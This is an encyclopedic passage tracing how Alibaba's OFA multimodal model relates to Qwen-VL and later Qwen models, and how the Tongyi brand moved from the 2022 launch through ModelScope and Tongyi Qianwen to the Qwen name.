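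Qwen-VL, published in August 2023, still generated text but did not use OFA's shared encoder-decoder. In *Qwen-VL*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) started from Qwen-7B, a decoder-only language model, and attached a vision encoder of 1.9 billion parameters and a small adapter. The encoder divides a 448-by-448-pixel picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 1,024 lists of numbers. The adapter compresses these to 256 and feeds them into the language model along with the text. Unlike OFA's encoder, Qwen-VL's vision encoder processes only the picture, which is combined with the question inside the language model.

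Qwen-VL also handles bounding boxes differently, writing their coordinates as ordinary text after scaling them to a range from 0 to just under 1,000, much as OFA does. OFA would write the box around the woman in the white blouse as four special tokens, while Qwen-VL would write roughly "(360,253),(661,964)", with a marker at each end. This makes the sequence longer, but the language model needs no separate vocabulary for positions.

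Qwen-VL's training followed OFA's more closely. In the second stage, the team trained the model on seven kinds of task together, including captioning, question answering, visual grounding and grounded captioning, and again used VQAv2 and RefCOCO. They dropped object detection and image infilling as separate tasks and added reading text in images. But the first stage used 1.4 billion image-text pairs, about seventy times OFA's 20 million.

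Qwen-VL scored 79.5 on VQAv2 as a single model, without a list of permitted answers. OFA+ had reached 71.7 under broadly similar conditions, so greater size and more data had closed most of the gap to finetuned models. On RefCOCO testA, Bai and colleagues list 92.26 for Qwen-VL and 83.67 for OFA Large, but the OFA score is almost certainly from before finetuning, because Wang and colleagues reported 92.93 for the finetuned Large version. So a finetuned OFA with a twentieth of Qwen-VL's parameters was still slightly better at this one task. ONE-PEACE scored 94.18 in the same comparison, barely above OFA Huge's 94.03.

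Seven of OFA's ten authors also signed at least one of three Qwen papers. Peng Wang, Junyang Lin, Shuai Bai, Chang Zhou and Jingren Zhou were among the nine who signed the Qwen-VL paper. All of them except Chang Zhou also signed the later Qwen3-VL report, along with Rui Men and An Yang, according to the citation in *PhoneQC* (2026), a study of smartphone inspection. Men, Yang, Lin and Jingren Zhou also signed the 2024 report on the language model Qwen2.5, according to the references in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026).

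### Later Qwen models

The Qwen team kept the arrangement of a vision encoder feeding a language model, with changes to how the two connect.

| Model | Images as input | Boxes as output | Main structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA (2022) | ResNet features, one list of numbers per patch | Four location tokens | Encoder and decoder for all data |
| OFA+ (2022) | Features from a vision network | Four box tokens | Encoder and decoder for all data |
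| Qwen-VL (2023) | Vision Transformer features, compressed to 256 lists | Numbers written as text | Vision encoder and decoder-only language model |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | Vision Transformer features, with each group of four merged | Coordinates from 0 to 1,000 | Vision encoder and decoder-only language model |

The model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) turns a picture into more or fewer lists of numbers depending on its size, instead of always using 256. It also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so fine visual detail is available alongside more abstract content. The previous version, Qwen2.5-VL, had not used coordinates scaled to 1,000, but the developers returned to them because they work better for pictures of different sizes and shapes. The largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion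 parameters and uses 22 billion for each token.

The next generation, Qwen3.5, dropped the extra connections to the early layers. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) compares the two generations and describes Qwen3.5 as the more integrated design, in which images and text interact directly after a first alignment step. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5's developers also trained it on mixed sequences of text, images and video from the start, instead of adding vision to a finished language model. In this respect, Qwen3.5 is closer to OFA than Qwen-VL was.

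Conflict between kinds of data has remained a concern. Qwen3-VL's developers changed how much each example counts in the loss, to balance text against images. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model trained on text, images and sound kept the text and vision abilities of Qwen models of the same size. OFA+ had not matched the separate models it was compared with.

For Qwen3.8-Omni (September 2026), the team went back to specialist models as an intermediate step. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes training separate models for areas such as coding, visual understanding and audio understanding, then training a single model on the combined examples they generated. The team reports that this causes less interference than finetuning one model directly on a mixture of tasks. Qwen3.8-Omni has separate encoders for vision, general audio and spatial audio, which carries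 the direction and distance of sounds, and it replies in text or speech.

It does not generate pictures, whereas OFA generated them with the same decoder that wrote its captions. The Qwen team has a separate model for generating images, and its September 2026 version can also edit them, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Image understanding, however, is now standard in the main models. Qwen4-Max has built-in vision, as 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) reported in November, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists text, images and video as inputs for the smaller open model that Alibaba released in December.

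## The Tongyi launch and the name's later use

Alibaba introduced the Tongyi name at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, seven months after publishing OFA. The conference ran from 1 to 3 September 2022, according to Wang's *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022), a report for China Daily. The speaker was Zhou Jingren, deputy head of DAMO Academy, who is listed on the OFA paper as Jingren Zhou. In 2021 he was head of DAMO's Intelligent Computing Lab, according to Huanqiu. OFA came from that lab's M6 team, according to Tianchi, Alibaba's data-science competition site.

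Until then, M6 and AliceMind had been separate brands, and in 2021 each had its own service platform for customers. Alibaba grouped them with OFA under the Tongyi name, but press coverage sometimes confused them. The South China Morning Post's *Alibaba unveils ChatGPT alternative Tongyi Qianwen under cloud services*, from April 2023, describes the event as the first presentation of a language model called AliceMind, which Zhou reportedly described as a multimodal model for text, images, audio and video. AliceMind had been public since March 2021 and dealt mainly with language, so the newspaper probably applied the description of another part of the family to it. Alibaba owned the paper at the time but did not immediately answer its questions for the article.

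Developers could already download OFA by then. AliceMind's project page dates PLUG, its largest model, to 1 September 2022, the day the conference opened. PLUG was more than a year old, so that date may mark a public release timed for the launch. Alibaba made its main release of models to developers two months later, on a new platform called ModelScope.

### A base, general models and industry models

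Alibaba described Tongyi as three layers. The bottom layer was a unified base called M6-OFA. The middle layer contained the general models: M6 for multimodal work, AliceMind for language and a separate line for vision. The top layer contained specialised models for particular industries. Taken literally, this description would mean that a tool for reading medical texts was a specialised version of AliceMind, and that AliceMind was derived from M6-OFA.

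The published models do not match that description. M6 and AliceMind were both public almost a year before OFA, so neither could originally have been built from it. OFA started from BART and similar language models, not from M6 or AliceMind. M6 and OFA shared developers and some ideas, such as using a ResNet to process image patches. The only link between AliceMind and OFA in their documentation is the Tongyi name. Alibaba may have built newer versions on the common base for its own use, but the versions it documented had separate origins.

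The base was recognisably OFA. In *Alibaba's New Multimodal ChatGPT Rival*, the blogger Programmer DD describes the same encoder-decoder design, with no layers added for particular tasks. The abilities the blogger lists, including visual grounding, visual entailment and document summaries, match the tasks tested in the OFA paper. The three principles the blogger names (unified architecture, modality and task) come almost word for word from the paper's subtitle.

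### Thirty tasks and gains of 2 to 10 percent

Alibaba claimed that Tongyi's base could handle more than 30 cross-modal tasks without any new structures. According to Programmer DD, the model had previously handled more than ten tasks, and an upgrade added others involving speech and human motion.

The account does not list the 30 tasks. The closest published work is OFASys, the training software that OFA's developers released in December 2022. Bai and colleagues supplied it with 23 example tasks, including speech and motion. The claim at the launch therefore probably referred to an internal stage of the same project. The total also depends on how tasks are counted, since captioning in Chinese and English could be one task or two.

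"Without new structures" is also ambiguous. It could mean that one set of weights performs all the tasks, or that developers finetune a separate copy of the model for each task. OFA's best results came from separate copies, and OFA+, its developers' later attempt at a single model, performed slightly worse.

The other claim was that Tongyi had improved results by 2 to 10 percent in more than 200 applications. Programmer DD's examples are shopping searches that combine text and images, computer-aided design, legal document analysis, medical text understanding, and open-ended conversation. Programmer DD doesn't say what measure was used or which systems Tongyi replaced.

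Without those details the figure is hard to interpret. If shoppers click on 5 percent of the products a search returns, a relative gain of 10 percent would raise this to 5.5 percent, while a gain of ten percentage points would raise it to 15 percent. Legal analysis and conversation also need different measures, so the range must combine results that aren't directly comparable. The minimum of 2 percent suggests that Alibaba counted only the successes, since a few of 200 real applications would probably show no improvement or a loss.

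The claim that the models were in wide use has better support. DAMO had told the South China Morning Post that clients and hundreds of internal applications, including Taobao, already used its language model.

Safety does not come up in either account of the launch. Alibaba did publish restrictions for one Tongyi model, the image generator on ModelScope.

### ModelScope and a model called simply "Tongyi"

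Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing business, opened ModelScope on 3 November 2022. Visitors could try models in a browser for free, finetune them, and run them on Alibaba's servers or elsewhere. The platform started with more than 300 models that DAMO had developed over five years, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Launches ModelScope Platform and New Solutions* (2022).

In that English announcement, "Tongyi" is a 5-billion-parameter model that turns text into pictures, and OFA is a separate model with 6 billion parameters. Two months earlier, Tongyi had been the name of the whole family, with OFA as its base. The Chinese version, Alibaba Group's *阿里雲推出 ModelScope開源模型即服務平台及全新解決方案促進商業創新* (2022), clears up part of the confusion by calling the first model the "Tongyi text-to-image large model" and the second the "OFA image-description large model". The English version shortens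 both names and omits the words that distinguish the first model from the Tongyi family.

The image generator works quite differently from OFA. ModelScope's *通义-文本生成图像大模型-中英文-通用领域*, the description that accompanied the model, sets out a chain of networks:

1. The text half of CLIP converts the written description into a list of numbers.
2. A Transformer similar to GPT uses this list to predict the numbers that CLIP would assign to a matching picture.
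3. A diffusion network, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels that fits the predicted numbers.
4. Two more diffusion networks enlarge the picture, first to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

The developers trained these networks separately. The Transformer in the second step has 24 layers and represents each item with 2,048 numbers. If its proportions are standard, it has about 12 × 2,048² × 24 ≈ 1.2 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of the total. OFA, by contrast, uses one decoder for both pictures and captions.

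The chain has an advantage that OFA's design lacks. Because the third step needs only CLIP's numbers for a picture, a user can start from a photograph instead of a description and get variations on it. Two photographs can also be blended. If CLIP assigns them the lists a and b, the software calculates

c = (1 − t) · a + t · b,

where t is between 0 and 1, and draws a picture from c. At t = 0.5 both photographs contribute equally.

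ModelScope reports a CLIP score of 0.28 for the model and 0.275 for Google's Imagen under the same test settings. The difference is very small, and the model itself includes CLIP. ModelScope also reports that the model could not produce legible writing, worked less well in Chinese than in English because most of its training text was English, and had trouble with complicated scenes.

The description also bans using the model for demeaning, pornographic or violent pictures and for false information. It warns that the results may reflect biases in the training data, which included LAION-5B, a very large public collection of pictures and captions from the web. The developers filtered the training pictures for visual quality, watermarks and duplicates. They list no filter for harmful content and no test of how the model responds to forbidden requests.

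Although Alibaba called ModelScope an open-source platform, people could use this model only through the website. According to the description, downloads would be available in a later version. The description also cites a 2023 paper, so the restriction was still in place some months after the launch.

The figure of 6 billion parameters for OFA is harder to explain. The largest version in the paper has 930 million, and a mid-November 2022 post by the OFA team, carried by Qiyuan Tech, also gives that as the largest released size. Neither version of the ModelScope announcement explains the difference. The Chinese name suggests a larger version built for describing images, which would fit both figures, but all the published test results are for the smaller models.

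### Tongyi Qianwen and Tongyi Wanxiang

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Alibaba turned its attention to chatbots. Feng reported in *Alibaba tests ChatGPT rival as Chinese tech giants like Baidu race* that an Alibaba spokeswoman had confirmed DAMO was testing one internally. On 9 February, Liao (2023) wrote in *Alibaba's Damo Academy Testing ChatGPT-Like Bot* that the company planned to build it into DingTalk, its office messaging service. Programmer DD wrote that the test version could draw pictures as well as answer questions and write code.

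Alibaba Cloud, rather than DAMO, unveiled the finished product, Tongyi Qianwen, on 11 April 2023. Zhou Jingren was by then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Businesses in China could apply to test the model, and Alibaba planned to add it to all its applications, beginning with DingTalk and the Tmall Genie smart speaker.

The Chinese names are easier to follow in their separate parts.

| Name | Characters | Meaning | Use |
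|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | 通义 | A principle that holds everywhere; literally "general" and "meaning" | The model family, from September 2022 |
| Tongyi Qianwen | 通义千问 | *Qianwen* is "a thousand questions" | The language model and chatbot, from April 2023 |
| Tongyi Wanxiang | 通义万相 | *Wanxiang* is "ten thousand appearances" | The image generator, from July 2023 |
| Qwen | none | A contraction of *Qianwen* | Open models from August 2023, later the whole line |

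Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, translates Tongyi Qianwen loosely as "truth from a thousand questions".

When Alibaba Cloud (2023) announced the chatbot, it used Tongyi in yet another sense, for a framework that unifies various AI models, including ones that turn text into images and short videos. It said that Tongyi Qianwen was based on this framework. This is very unlikely to mean that the developers built the chatbot from OFA's weights, because Qwen-7B, a small related model that Alibaba published in August, has only a decoder, while OFA also has an encoder.

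The abilities OFA was known for were also largely missing at first. Alibaba Cloud promised to add image understanding and image generation "soon", but 鍾, writing for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, included multimodal understanding in Zhou's list of what the model could do. A demonstration for DingTalk that turned a photograph of a hand-drawn sketch into a small working application also required some way of reading images. The company may have used another model for that step, or shown a function that customers did not yet have.

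In July 2023, ten months after the Tongyi launch, Alibaba Cloud introduced image generation as a separate product, Tongyi Wanxiang, which businesses in China could apply to test. In the same announcement it introduced ModelScopeGPT, which uses a language model to pass each part of a request to a suitable specialist model on ModelScope. For example, one model might write a story and another might illustrate it. OFA's developers had tried to replace such collections of specialists with a single model.

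Tongyi Qianwen opened to the general public on 13 September 2023, after the Chinese authorities approved its registration, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). A larger version followed on 31 October. Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Cloud Releases LLM Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 and Industry-specific Models* (2023) claims that it was better at reasoning, following complicated instructions and avoiding invented facts. Alibaba released industry-specific models with it, and so returned to the top layer of the 2022 plan, now alongside a language model.

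### How Qwen replaced Tongyi

The shorter name, "Qwen", spread through the models Alibaba gave away. On 3 August 2023 the company published Qwen-7B and a conversational version, Qwen-7B-Chat. Researchers could use them freely, as could companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users, according to TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023). Developers outside China therefore downloaded the models under the name "Qwen", while Alibaba's customers in China were using Tongyi Qianwen.

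For a while the company used the names Tongyi and Qwen for overlapping things. At its annual conference in September 2024, Alibaba Cloud (2024) announced that its "foundational model Tongyi" had more than 300,000 customers, up from 90,000 in May. It also released the Qwen2.5 models there and described Qwen as a series of language models that had started in April 2023. Tongyi Qianwen dates from that month, so the company had applied the new name retroactively to the original chatbot.

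The two names still coexisted a year later. In a 2025 interview with Zhou, Huanqiu put the "Tongyi family" at more than 300 models, from half a billion parameters to over a trillion. Xiao's *Alibaba's Yunqi Conference marks first major AI showcase, stock rallies* described seven new models that September as part of the "Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen)" brand. They handled language, speech and multimodal work, so a name first used for a text chatbot now applied to nearly everything Tongyi had covered in 2022. ModelScope grew from 800 models in April 2023 to more than 70,000 by mid-2025, when it had 16 million users, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

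Alibaba also used the name Tongyi for the organisation that developed the models, Tongyi Lab. Junyang Lin, another of OFA's authors, led the work on Qwen there until he left Alibaba in March 2026. That month Alibaba set up a group called Alibaba Token Hub, and on 8 June it merged the Tongyi model unit into Token Foundry. Zhou Jingren became chief scientist, and Liu Dayiheng reportedly became head of Qwen. The new names refer to tokens, the units that models process and generate and that cloud companies usually charge by.

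In late 2026, the name Tongyi is used mainly as part of 通义千问, the full Chinese name of Qwen. Alibaba generally gives new models only the short name, as with Qwen4-Max. Its current image generator, Qwen-Image, also uses the short name, although in November 2022 the only model Alibaba called simply "Tongyi" was an image generator.
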